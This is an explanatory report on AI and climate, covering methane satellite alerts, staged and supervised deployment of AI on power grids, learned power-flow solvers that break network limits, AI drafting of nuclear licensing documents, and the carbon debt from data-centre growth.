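Detecting methane by satellite, however quickly and accurately, does little to cut emissions unless others act on the alerts. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) Methane Alert and Response System looks for large plumes in satellite data and notifies the governments and companies responsible. AI models flagged 80% to 85% of confirmed detections before an expert reviewed them, and they let analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, according to UNEP's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). Martin Krause of UNEP said, "the challenge is no longer finding emissions but acting on them".

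The response rate supports him. It rose from 1% of alerts in 2024 to 12% in 2025, according to OGN News. By July 2026 it was still 13%, and only ten countries had reached the UN's target of 80%, according to UN News' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). The United States, with about a tenth of the large oil and gas events the system has tracked, answered around 2% of its alerts in 2025, according to the campaign group Earthworks' *Big Oil's Big Methane Is Still a Big Problem*.

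Operators or governments can respond to an alert without stopping the emissions. Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* that by early 2026 the system had sent alerts about more than 5,600 plumes from over 1,500 oil and gas sources. Operators or governments had explained the cause and status of about 170 sources, or 11%, and had stopped the emissions at nearly 25, or under 2%.

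The number of repairs has since grown quickly. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reports 46 repaired sources in 13 countries by November, five of them since June. That is only 3% of even the older total of 1,500 sources.

That percentage understates what the alerts achieve, because many of the sources were not repairable leaks. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues say that most of the plumes they have had feedback on came from permitted, short-lived events such as planned maintenance and emergency releases. Some repairs take months or years, and the team does not count temporary fixes. If 70% of the 1,500 sources were short-lived, 450 would remain, and the 46 repairs would be about 10% of them. UNEP could make its results easier to judge by publishing repairs as a share of persistent leaks.

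UNEP says that the sources repaired by July had emitted an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane, and compares the benefit to removing the annual emissions of almost 24 million cars. But that tonnage is what the sources emitted, not what the repairs avoided. The repairs could have avoided more, if a well would have leaked for another decade, or nothing, if the operator had already booked the repair. The car comparison also uses methane's warming effect over 20 years, which is about 80 times that of carbon dioxide. Over 100 years it is about 30 times, and the same methane would equal about 9 million cars.

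UNEP could randomise how it follows up on unanswered alerts, since nobody would want to withhold news of a large leak to create a control group. For example, half of the alerts could be followed by a phone call from a local engineer and the other half by a second email. Comparing repairs between the two groups would show which follow-up works better, and the trial would cost little compared with a satellite.

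Confirming a repair by satellite can take many passes. If a faulty flare releases methane on 30% of passes, three images in a row will show no methane about a third of the time even without a repair (0.7³ = 0.34). It takes nine such images in a row to bring that chance below 5%. An operator's maintenance record or a visit with a handheld detector could show in a day whether the flare has been fixed.

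## Connecting AI to grids and other critical systems

One wrong instruction on a power grid can damage equipment or black out a region, which is far more serious than a cold morning in an office that is testing a new heating controller. Even a system that saved energy in a field trial must be shown to fail safely before anyone connects it to live controls.

In August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room stopped working, and staff did not notice for more than an hour. They missed the first of a series of line failures that blacked out about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software was conventional, and its failure did so much harm because the screens looked normal. An AI system could cause the same problem if its wrong answers look plausible.

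### Five stages

Engineers can limit this risk by expanding an AI system's authority in stages. The conditions below come from ordinary engineering practice rather than any single standard.

| Stage | Condition for entry | Typical failure | How it shows | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on past data | A fixed baseline, and records of what staff knew at the time | The test uses data that arrived later, such as corrected meter readings | Scores drop once live data replace the archive | The existing tool stays in use |
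| Shadow mode | Better results than the baseline, including on the worst days | Live data arrive late or with gaps | Missing or implausible outputs | The existing tool still drives every decision |
| Advice to operators | Enough difficult hours in shadow mode, and a log of all inputs and outputs | Staff accept bad advice or ignore good advice | Staff approve deliberately wrong test cases, or almost never use the tool | Staff return to the previous procedure |
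| Control within fixed limits | A separate device enforces the limits, and staff have practised switching the system off | The system swings back and forth or keeps pushing against a limit | Frequent reversals, and alarms from the limiting device | A conventional controller takes over automatically |
| Wider autonomy | A long record of limited control that includes real emergencies | Conditions unlike any in the record, with no time for staff to step in | Disagreement with an independent model, or equipment disconnecting | The fixed limits return, and staff can run the grid by hand |

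In shadow mode, a system runs on live data but its outputs have no effect. A long run without errors doesn't show that the system never fails, only that failures are probably rare. If it makes n independent decisions without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so a year without a failure puts the limit at about one in 35,000, which still allows about three failures a year.

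Most of those decisions are also easy. If the grid was under severe strain for only 20 hours that year, the controller made 240 decisions in those hours, and its failure rate under severe strain could still be more than 1%. Staying in shadow mode for another decade would delay the benefits, so operators also replay past emergencies and simulate new ones.

Shadow mode can't show how the grid would respond to the system's instructions, because nobody carries them out. The first live instructions should therefore be small. If a controller can move a battery's output by no more than 5 megawatts from its schedule, ordinary reserves can cover its worst mistake. Google took a similar approach when it gave software direct control of data-centre cooling. Both the AI system and the site's own control system checked each instruction against limits the operators had set, and staff could return to conventional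 control at any time.

Many useful systems never need to do more than give advice. Quartz Solar, for example, only has to provide forecasts that control-room staff can use to set reserves.

### Why a fast answer can break a limit

Optimal power flow is a calculation that grid operators and planners repeat constantly. They choose the output of every power station so that the total cost is as low as possible, every customer gets power, and no equipment exceeds its limits. Engineers call each connection point on the grid a bus. In simplified form, the problem is:

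minimise Σ cost(P), subject to power balance and V_min ≤ V ≤ V_max at every bus, and |S| ≤ S_max on every line

Here P is a station's output, V is the voltage at a bus and S is the power flowing along a line. The power balance equations come from the physics of alternating current, which makes them hard to solve. The limits matter because overloaded lines heat up and sag, and high voltage can damage equipment and make generators disconnect. In April 2025 a chain of such disconnections blacked out Spain and Portugal.

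Conventional solvers improve an answer step by step, and they slow down when the grid is under strain. In one example from *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model of the Texas grid took 24 seconds to solve at normal demand and 83 seconds when demand rose by less than 10%. A planner would need nearly ten days to test 10,000 cases one after another at 83 seconds each. A neural network trained on solved cases can suggest an answer in milliseconds.

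The suggestion may be very close to the best answer and still be unsafe. Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts. A distant plant sells power at £20 a megawatt-hour over a line that can carry 100 megawatts, and a plant in the city charges £60. The best solution is to take 100 megawatts from the distant plant and 50 from the local one, for £5,000 an hour. A neural network that is off by 3 megawatts might suggest 103 and 47. That costs £4,880, or 2.4% less, but it overloads the line by 3%. The cheapest safe solution is usually right at one or more limits, so even a small error can exceed one.

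In *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026), Liu, He and colleagues found the same problem when they compared about a dozen methods on standard test grids with 30, 118 and 300 buses. On a simplified version of the task for the largest grid, linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost but still broke network limits. *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) also describes a method that appeared to save money only because it severely violated constraints. A buyer should be suspicious of any learned solution that costs less than the solver's.

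Part of the cause is the training objective. *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning* (2026) notes that the default, squared error, measures accuracy without enforcing the limits. Developers can add penalties for breaking them, but a model may still satisfy some limits and violate others. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), one network's median violation of generators' reactive-power limits was 0.03 units, while its median error in the balance of active power was 21 units.

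Bhan and colleagues describe a more basic obstacle, which is that safe operating points can form separate regions with unsafe points between them. A neural network's output changes continuously as demand changes, so it can't move from one safe region to another without passing through unsafe points. They trained their model on a relaxed version of the problem, which penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them and has no such gaps. The output then needs to be corrected before anyone can rely on it.

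A conventional solver can check and correct a suggestion in four steps:

1. Take the suggested generator settings and solve the power-flow equations to find the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line.
2. Compare each result with its limit.
3. Repeat the check with each important line or generator out of service, because a grid has to survive the loss of any one of them.
4. If a limit is broken, run the full optimisation. If that fails too, return to the last plan that passed.

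The correction can use up much of the time saved. On the 300-bus grid, Liu and colleagues needed about 18 milliseconds per case for one learned method and its power-flow calculation. Adding a solver to repair the result raised that to 1,553 milliseconds. Every test case needed the repair, and it failed in 108 of 1,000 cases. Staff can see when a solver fails, but a neural network returns a complete set of numbers even when they are useless.

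Liu and colleagues also trained models under normal conditions and then tested them on a heavily loaded version of the 118-bus grid. The top-ranked method's average error in generator output rose from 0.3% to 87%. The test was harsh because the operating limits had also changed and the model received only the demand at each bus. Only the two methods that recalculated the answer using the new limits kept violations low. A milder test roughly doubled the spread of demand. Errors, violations and cost gaps then typically doubled in the full problem and tripled in the simplified version.

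A safer way to gain speed is to use the network's suggestion as the solver's starting point. On the Texas model, this cut the number of solver steps by a factor of about 7.5. The conventional solver still produces the final answer, so a poor suggestion mostly wastes time. For rough planning studies that don't need an exactly safe answer, engineers can use the suggestion directly and send the promising cases to the solver.

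### What grid operators were using by late 2026

AI in grid control rooms mostly gives advice. CAISO, which runs California's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that each night AI agents now analyse more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. Staff see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

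Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO, and gives no figure for the analyst hours saved or the problems missed. The missed problems matter most. Suppose 25 of a night's 500 requests would leave the grid short of power and the agents flag 90% of them. The two or three they miss would do little harm if staff still read every request, but would go through if staff read only the flagged ones. The engineers on the panel Khuhro describes recommended comparing AI results with those of older methods and testing separately for each part of the grid.

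The American grid operator PJM uses a tool called HyperQ to check companies' applications to connect power plants, including their proof that they control the land. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026), Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, sees many more uses for AI, such as planning outages and improving forecasts, but writes, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) also presents machine learning as support for operators' decisions. A US national laboratory is developing an assistant called eGridGPT and a tool that interprets alarms. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes these, too, as help for operators.

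Grids have used automatic control based on fixed rules for decades. Relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and software adjusts generators every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance. AI acts without human approval mainly at the edges of the grid, where commercial software trades electricity and dispatches batteries, and thermostats respond to prices. Each battery's own controller still enforces its physical limits. None of the operators described here reports giving a learned model direct control of its transmission network.

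Utilities need a reliable record of what an AI system does, even if it only gives advice. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, an expert told Wilden (2026) that few utilities would be able to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what actions it had taken and why. Without that record, engineers can't tell after an incident whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the person who accepted its advice. In September 2026, New York regulators who had audited utilities' use of AI warned of a "growing dependency" that creates new risks for critical infrastructure, according to Utility Dive.

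### Faster studies for new power plants

Before a power plant can connect, engineers simulate the grid with the plant added, find any overloaded lines and work out which upgrades its owner must pay for. Faster studies can cut emissions by connecting clean plants sooner. A 200-megawatt wind farm with a load factor of 35% produces about 613,000 megawatt-hours a year. If it displaces gas power at 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, connecting it a year earlier avoids about 245,000 tonnes, not far below the annual saving claimed for Quartz Solar. A faster study achieves this only if the study is holding up the project. Connecting a gas plant sooner may add emissions.

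The best documented case is MISO, which runs the grid in 15 central US states and Manitoba. According to ESIG, an association of grid engineers, MISO has used software called SUGAR for the first phase of its studies of applications to connect to the grid, starting with the group it opened in 2022. SUGAR builds the grid models, finds overloads and proposes upgrades, according to MISO's *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc* (2026). AI is a loose label for SUGAR, because Westphal, in *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*, describes written rules for choosing upgrades rather than a trained model. Those rules make the results easier to audit.

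*Accelerate Interconnection*, a page from Enverus, which sells the SUGAR software, reports that SUGAR took about 10 days to reproduce a manual study that had taken nearly two years, with upgrade costs within 1% of the original. The result is impressive, but the comparison favours the software because a repeat study can start from data that engineers have already corrected, while the original two years probably included waiting for information and for developers' decisions.

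Live use has been slower. RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)* lists reports that MISO found the software effective and faster than its old simulations, but that MISO's 2022 and 2023 study cycles fell behind schedule again during the move to the automated process.

The studies are only part of the wait. *i2X Studies, Tools, and Interconnection Consistency and Harmonization* (2026), a set of slides from a US Department of Energy forum, includes figures from the developer Engie that put the first phase at about 140 days, the second at about 80, and the whole process from the first phase to a signed agreement at about 373. If software cut the first phase to 10 days and changed nothing else, the total would fall by about a third, to about 243 days.

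Many projects wait far longer because other projects drop out. About 73% of applicants have historically withdrawn. When one leaves, the upgrades that the others need can change, so MISO has to study them again. Some projects from the 2020 cycle were still in restudy in June 2026, and Engie expects projects from that cycle to start operating in 2030 or later. Software can shorten each restudy, but developers must still renegotiate contracts and post new guarantees.

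Rule changes have also helped. A cap on applications, along with other reforms, reduced new requests from about 123 gigawatts in the 2023 cycle to 78 in the 2025 cycle. By May 2026, a separate fast track for urgently needed plants had taken in 58 projects with nearly 28 gigawatts, and 25 of them, with about 11 gigawatts, had agreements. MISO credits that result to the special process, so it isn't evidence that the software works.

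Developers stake millions of dollars on interconnection studies, so they need to be able to check them. MISO publishes its models so that customers can repeat the analysis with other software, according to ESIG (2025). Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* calls for this kind of transparency wherever grid operators automate their studies.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid west of MISO's, is working with Hitachi and the chip company NVIDIA on faster studies, according to the American Public Power Association. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US government's Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science, is funding tools for connection studies and grid operations.

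### Nuclear licensing

People disagree about whether faster nuclear licensing is a benefit. A reactor developer must submit extensive paperwork to convince the regulator that its design is safe. NuScale, an American developer, said its design application took more than two million hours of work and cost over $500 million.

Developers and government laboratories are trying to use AI to write nuclear licensing documents faster. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that assembles engineering and safety reports from existing documents for people to check. In 2026 the Department of Energy reported that another tool had drafted about 200 pages of licensing documents in a day, which it said usually takes a team four to six weeks. The Genesis Mission aims to deliver reactors at least twice as fast. A presidential order of May 2025 required the US Nuclear Regulatory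 Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by the safety specialists Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, objects to using generative AI in nuclear licensing and to loosening nuclear rules to power AI. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants the US government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that language models make frequent factual errors and that even tiny errors can compromise safety.

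The conclusion is stronger than the evidence on accuracy supports. One of the cited studies, from November 2024, tested models on short factual questions, whereas a licensing tool works from the applicant's own documents. Models have also improved a great deal since then. Human engineers make mistakes too, so a useful trial would compare the errors that remain after review with and without the tool. No such trial has been published in nuclear licensing.

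A stronger concern is how people would use the tools. Engineers often find flaws in a design while writing its safety analysis, and someone who only checks a fluent draft may not think as hard. Reviews also work best when they are independent. If an applicant misses 5% of errors and the regulator misses 10% of those, together they miss 0.5%. If both rely on the same model and it misses the same errors in each role, they could miss up to 5%.

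Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, warn that such mistakes can stay hidden for decades. At Fukushima, engineers chose the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, and both choices contributed to the accident in 2011. Verma and Williams argue that careless decisions now about AI in the design, operation and regulation of reactors could also contribute to later accidents.

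AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* also criticises the shortened deadlines and orders that weakened the NRC's independence. A good drafting tool makes a short deadline easier to meet, but it doesn't give the regulator's experts more time to think. According to the institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Khlaaf criticised Department of Energy slides that, in her view, proposed removing human intervention.

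The time that faster licensing could save depends on the project. The developers of two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, but the first reactor did not enter service until 2023. Halving the review would have saved two years out of fifteen. Licensing may be a larger share of the wait for small factory-built reactors. Their developers could use AI to search old documents and check that figures are consistent, while engineers write and sign the safety analysis.

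### Rules and dates

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. The AI system's supplier must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. Software that disconnects a line to prevent an overload would probably count as a safety component, while a solar forecast probably would not.

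These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*), and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by their own safety laws (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems already on the market by their start date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a utility that buys in 2027 should write the logging and oversight requirements into its contract.

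In North America, the main rules for connecting AI to the grid are the mandatory grid standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which apply whatever software a control room uses. Operators must be certified, assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and follow cybersecurity rules. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, summarised by the American Public Power Association, but it is guidance and creates no new duties.

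### Cyber risk and operators' skills

Connecting an AI system to a grid gives attackers another way in. The IEA warns that AI also makes cyberattacks easier and more powerful. Utilities can reduce the risk by giving the system read-only access until it needs to send commands, and by keeping the device that enforces its limits on a separate network. Some are considering models that run entirely on their own computers, so that sensitive data never leave the site.

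Every fallback in the table of stages also depends on people who can still do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine tasks through which operators learn and leaves them the rare emergencies. Staff turnover makes this worse. If 15% of a control room's staff leave each year, after five years more than half of the team will never have worked there without the AI tool. Control rooms already train staff on simulators, so they could add sessions without the tool and sessions in which it gives wrong advice.

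## Deciding how fast to deploy

Another year of testing an AI system may prevent a blackout, but during that year power stations will burn fuel that the system could have saved. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much safer the system becomes. Emissions from data centres should be weighed in a similar way, except that they are close to certain and begin on the first day of operation.

### When a delay pays

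A delay is worth its cost if

(p_now − p_later) × L > B

Here p_now is the probability of a serious failure if the system starts work today, p_later is that probability if it starts after more testing, L is the loss a failure would cause, and B is the benefit given up by waiting.

Suppose a tool would avoid 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each tonne does $200 of damage. A year's delay then costs $2 billion. If a failure would cost $10 billion, a year of extra testing is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of failure by more than 20 percentage points. If engineers already put that probability at 15%, even perfect testing couldn't justify the delay.

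A few weeks of testing could still be worth the delay. Each month of delay costs about $167 million, so a month of testing needs to cut the probability of a $10 billion loss by only 1.7 percentage points. If that probability starts at 10% and testing halves it every two months, it falls by 2.9 points in the first month, 2.1 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The operator should therefore stop after two months, which would cost $333 million in lost benefits and prevent $500 million of expected losses. A full year of testing would cost $2 billion and prevent about $980 million of expected losses.

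Both the benefit and the loss are easy to misestimate. The benefit should be what the tool will save in practice. If staff will follow its advice only a third of the time, a year's delay costs about $670 million and the threshold drops to 6.7 points. Estimates of the loss often count only the accident itself. But a blackout blamed on AI might lead regulators to switch the tool off for five years, which would forfeit another $10 billion of savings. That doubles the loss and halves the original threshold to 10 points, so even someone who cares only about emissions has a reason to be careful.

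Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but the rule is still useful. Instead of arguing about caution in general, engineers can roughly estimate how many serious faults the next month of tests will find.

### The price of a tonne and of a blackout

The $200 comes from estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including damage far in the future. Resources for the Future's *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* recommends the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 figure of $190 in 2020 dollars, or about $240 in 2026 dollars. This figure counts future damage for less, by around 2% a year, and a higher discount rate would lower it. Including wildfires and the loss of species, which the estimate leaves out, would raise it.

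Other estimates are lower. A study described by UC Davis found an average of $132 across 1,800 published values, before adjusting for damage that the models omit. In January 2026, a team at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography included harm to the oceans for the first time and raised its total from $51 to $97.20, according to Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026). At values from $97 to $240, delaying the hypothetical tool by a year costs about $1 billion to $2.4 billion, and the threshold ranges from 10 to 24 points.

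The American federal government now values the climate damage from emissions at zero, according to a November 2025 article by Nicholas Roy and Geoffroy Dolphin of Resources for the Future. *Embrace federalism*, a post on a climate campaign's forum, quotes the article. An agency that uses zero counts no climate damage from waiting, so it will favour long delays for any tool whose main benefit is lower emissions.

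These prices apply only to carbon dioxide. Methane does most of its damage within a few decades, so Resources for the Future warns against converting it to carbon dioxide equivalent and multiplying by the carbon dioxide price. Anyone valuing a methane-detection system should use the separate social cost of methane.

The cost of a major blackout is just as uncertain. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, in which AI played no known part, affected 60 million people (PISM, *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*). CaixaBank estimated from card payments and cash withdrawals that it cost Spain nearly €400 million (The Brussels Times, *Blackout cost Spain €400 million*, 2025). The Spanish government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million (Catalan News, *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m*, 2025). The business lobby CEOE put the cost at €1.6 billion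 and noted that refineries might need a week or more to resume full operation and that some industrial ovens had been damaged (Insurance Journal, 2025). The investment bank RBC estimated €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion, or up to $5.1 billion, according to EPRINC (2025), which also attributes seven deaths to the outage.

If the invented tool's worst failure were a blackout like this one, the threshold would be 39 points using RBC's top figure. The other three estimates are all below $2 billion, so on those figures a year's delay wouldn't pay even if it cut the chance of a blackout from 100% to zero. That conclusion leaves out the deaths and any later ban on the tool, and few regulators would accept it. The $10 billion in the example is closer to the cost of the 2003 North American blackout, which the official US-Canadian investigation estimated at $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States,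 in 2003 dollars.

### Why a forecast can move faster than a controller

When a solar forecast is wrong, control-room staff can return to the old one the same day, and the reserves they already hold cover most of the error. If Quartz Solar cuts emissions by the claimed 300,000 tonnes a year, using it for a month avoids about $5 million in damage. If its worst plausible mistake meant buying $10 million of emergency power, a month's delay would have to cut the probability of that mistake by 50 percentage points to be worthwhile. A few weeks in shadow mode, including some difficult days, would probably be enough.

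Quartz Solar's finished version came nearly three years after its first operational one. At the claimed rate, having the finished version throughout that period would have saved up to 875,000 tonnes of emissions, worth $175 million, minus whatever the early version saved.

A grid controller can disconnect equipment within seconds, before anyone can reverse its decision, so its possible loss is far larger. Developers can make part of that loss reversible by starting small. If the tool worth $2 billion a year were a controller and ran only a tenth of the power stations at first, it would earn $100 million in six months. Ordinary reserves could then perhaps limit the cost of its worst failure to $200 million. At a 10% probability of failure, the expected loss would be $20 million, which is less than the $100 million gained, so starting small would be better than waiting.

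Small, closely supervised use also finds faults that don't show up in shadow mode, where the system's instructions aren't carried out. If half of the serious faults appear only when the grid responds to live instructions, another year in shadow mode won't reveal those faults. Operators would therefore do better to move some of the time they now spend on shadow mode to supervising small live deployments.

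Learning by use is a poor way to deal with rare, very large losses. In each grid emergency, a controller might have a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion blackout and a 0.1% chance of damaging so much equipment that a region loses power for weeks, at a cost of $500 billion. The expected loss would be $100 million from the blackout and $500 million from the equipment damage. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of the larger loss is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 emergencies without such a failure, more than any grid has. Engineers have to limit the damage instead, with independent protection, spare transformers and different software on neighbouring grids.

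Many small systems can together have the effect of a large one. Spencer and Singh describe an AI platform that manages 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in eight European countries and can shift 2 gigawatts of demand. A mistake in one device leaves a room too warm, but a faulty update that switched all of them at once would have roughly the effect of losing two large power stations. The supplier should therefore send each update to a small share of devices first.

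The people who decide how fast to deploy rarely bear the consequences of both delay and failure. A grid operator takes the blame for a blackout but gets little credit for avoided emissions, so it has an incentive to wait too long. A supplier is paid when the system goes live, and its contract may cap what it owes after a failure. A regulator can correct for this by asking the operator to quantify the harm from delay and the supplier to quantify the harm from failure.

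### What slows adoption now

Most of today's delay in deploying AI does not improve safety. In an IEA survey, energy companies most often named a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier, followed by limited knowledge of what AI could do for them and worries about data protection, according to Spencer and Singh. High costs came fourth, and missing digital infrastructure was near the bottom. The survey asked only for the single greatest barrier, so a company with too few sensors may still have answered "skills".

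From 2018 to 2024, the share of AI professionals in utilities, oil, gas and mining averaged 40% lower than in industries such as finance, education and technology. Many energy companies hire AI consultants to fill the gap, but the consultants often know little about energy markets and regulation. Training existing staff avoids that problem but takes longer.

Data and equipment also hold companies back. Spencer and Singh found records of demand, outages and equipment condition scattered across old computer systems and separate departments, often in incompatible formats. Only 10% to 15% of gas meters are smart, a much lower share than for electricity meters. Grid operators also have legal duties to protect their control systems from cyberattacks, which limit what data they can share and where they can run an AI model.

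A 2025 industry survey published by the oil company ADNOC ranked the barriers differently. Cybersecurity came first and data quality second, cited by 45% of leaders, ahead of cost and a shortage of skilled people. The two surveys asked different people, and companies may also meet the barriers in sequence, first finding that their staff don't know how to use AI, then discovering problems with their data when they expand a pilot.

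The World Economic Forum calls the shortages of skills and data largely self-inflicted. That is somewhat harsh on a utility whose regulator won't let it recover the cost of software, but the Forum is right about the remedy, because better AI models would not solve either shortage. A company that spends two years failing to recruit a data engineer loses two years of benefit without making its system any less likely to fail. A security review, by contrast, can find real weaknesses, so a company should cut it short only if the expected loss is small.

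### How carbon debt builds up

Companies that build data centres often argue that AI will later avoid enough emissions to make up for those it causes now. Analysts can test this argument year by year by tracking carbon debt, which is the emissions AI has added since a chosen starting date minus those it has avoided over the same period.

In a simple case, AI adds 0.3 gigatonnes every year, and its yearly savings start at zero and grow steadily by 0.05 gigatonnes a year. After t years the debt is:

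debt = 0.3 × t − ½ × 0.05 × t²

The debt grows until year 6, when yearly savings reach 0.3 gigatonnes and match yearly emissions. By then AI has added 1.8 gigatonnes and avoided 0.9, which leaves a debt of 0.9. A company could truthfully announce that year that AI now saves as much as it emits, although total savings don't catch up with total emissions until year 12.

| Change to the example | Largest debt | When it peaks | When savings repay it |
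|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 Gt | Year 6 | Year 12 |
| Savings begin two years late | 1.5 Gt | Year 8 | Nearly year 16 |
| Savings grow twice as fast | 0.45 Gt | Year 3 | Year 6 |
| Added emissions are half as large | 0.23 Gt | Year 3 | Year 6 |
| Data centres begin two years late but savings do not | 0.3 Gt | Year 6 | Midway between years 9 and 10 |

Halving the added emissions cuts the largest debt by three-quarters, because the debt grows more slowly and stops growing sooner. The last row applies only if the tools can go ahead without the new data centres, and it leaves out the value of everything else those data centres would have been used for.

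### Charabi's estimate

In June 2026 the geographer Yassine Charabi published a global model of this debt. Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that rapid deployment could add almost 3 gigatonnes of CO2 before AI's savings begin to outweigh its footprint. *ИИ обещает спасти климат. Но сначала отправит планету в десятилетнюю углеродную яму* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian technology news site, explains that the model combines projections of data-centre growth and energy use with emissions from chip manufacturing, how long operators keep equipment, and the carbon intensity of each grid. Charabi ran the model 10,000 times to cover the uncertainty in these inputs.

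In the fastest scenario, what Charabi calls AI's "carbon valley" lasts almost ten years. Yearly savings match yearly emissions at the end of 2031, when the carbon debt is about 2.85 gigatonnes. Each year of delay in using AI to make industry cleaner adds about 0.45 gigatonnes.

These numbers are high compared with the IEA's. If data-centre emissions double steadily to 350 million tonnes in 2035, they will total about 1.6 gigatonnes from 2025 to 2031, even before subtracting any savings. Chip manufacturing would add something, but probably not enough to make up the difference. Charabi's fastest scenario must therefore involve faster growth, dirtier electricity or an earlier starting date. The figure of 0.45 gigatonnes for each year of delay is also high. In the simple example, each year that savings start late adds one year's emissions to the largest debt, which suggests that AI emits about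 0.45 gigatonnes a year, more than the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035.

The result is best read as a bad case rather than a forecast. It equals about four weeks of the world's energy emissions and would cause roughly 0.001 °C of warming by the rule of thumb used earlier. At $200 a tonne, it would cause $570 billion of damage if later savings never offset it. Both descriptions are accurate, but advocates on each side will probably quote only the one that supports their case.

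In *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget*, a post about the paper, Charabi's team calls for faster clean electricity supply, higher efficiency and open accounting of emissions. The researchers do not conclude that AI should stop, and they say they avoided assuming that later efficiency would solve the problem by itself.

### Harm that repayment does not undo

Even if AI eventually cuts as much carbon as it emitted, that won't reverse all the damage done in the meantime. Sterman and Turliuk write that "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality". Sterman told MIT Sloan that melted ice sheets will not refreeze, and that later emissions cuts from AI will not bring back burned forests, lost crops or destroyed homes.

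They also claim in their abstract that the additional warming itself will persist for decades to millennia after AI has repaid the debt. This is harder to accept in full, because warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. If AI adds a gigatonne now and avoids one in 2038, the temperature afterwards should be close to what it would have been without either. The damage done before then and slow changes such as ice loss would remain. How much that matters depends on the size of the debt and how long it lasts. The debt in the example peaks at 0.9 gigatonnes, which adds about 0.0004 °C.

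The greater danger is that the emissions savings never come. MIT Sloan lists the steps between an AI-assisted invention and lower emissions, which include building a pilot plant, raising capital and expanding around the world. Data centres need capital and construction too, but investors are already paying for them. Making sure that new data centres add less carbon in the first place would limit the harm if the savings don't come.

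### Does AI pay for clean power?

Defenders of rapid data-centre growth reply that it gets clean power plants built. Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA. The capacity of planned small nuclear reactors with agreements to supply data centres rose from 25 to 45 gigawatts during the year, and one operator ordered the largest battery project yet by energy capacity. Such orders can bring down costs for everyone else, as early orders for solar panels did.

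The IEA doesn't expect the first of those reactors until around 2030, and the renewable contracts cut emissions only when they lead to new plants.

*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when AI's energy demand displaces fossil fuels and when it prolongs their use. In the model, a policymaker decides how much renewable capacity to provide for AI, and a developer then decides how capable to make its system. Energy use is proportional to capability raised to the power 1 + α, so if α is 0.5, doubling capability takes about 2.8 times as much energy.

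The outcome depends on what customers will pay for the better system. If they will pay three times as much, the developer has a reason to keep developing AI even on fossil power, so extra renewables allow more AI without replacing gas and coal. If they will pay only twice as much, energy costs hold the developer back, and enough renewable capacity can supply all of AI's demand. Gui and Dai suggest that today's frontier models may fit the first case. If so, AI that makes renewables somewhat cheaper can prolong fossil use, unless they become cheap enough to supply all of AI's power.

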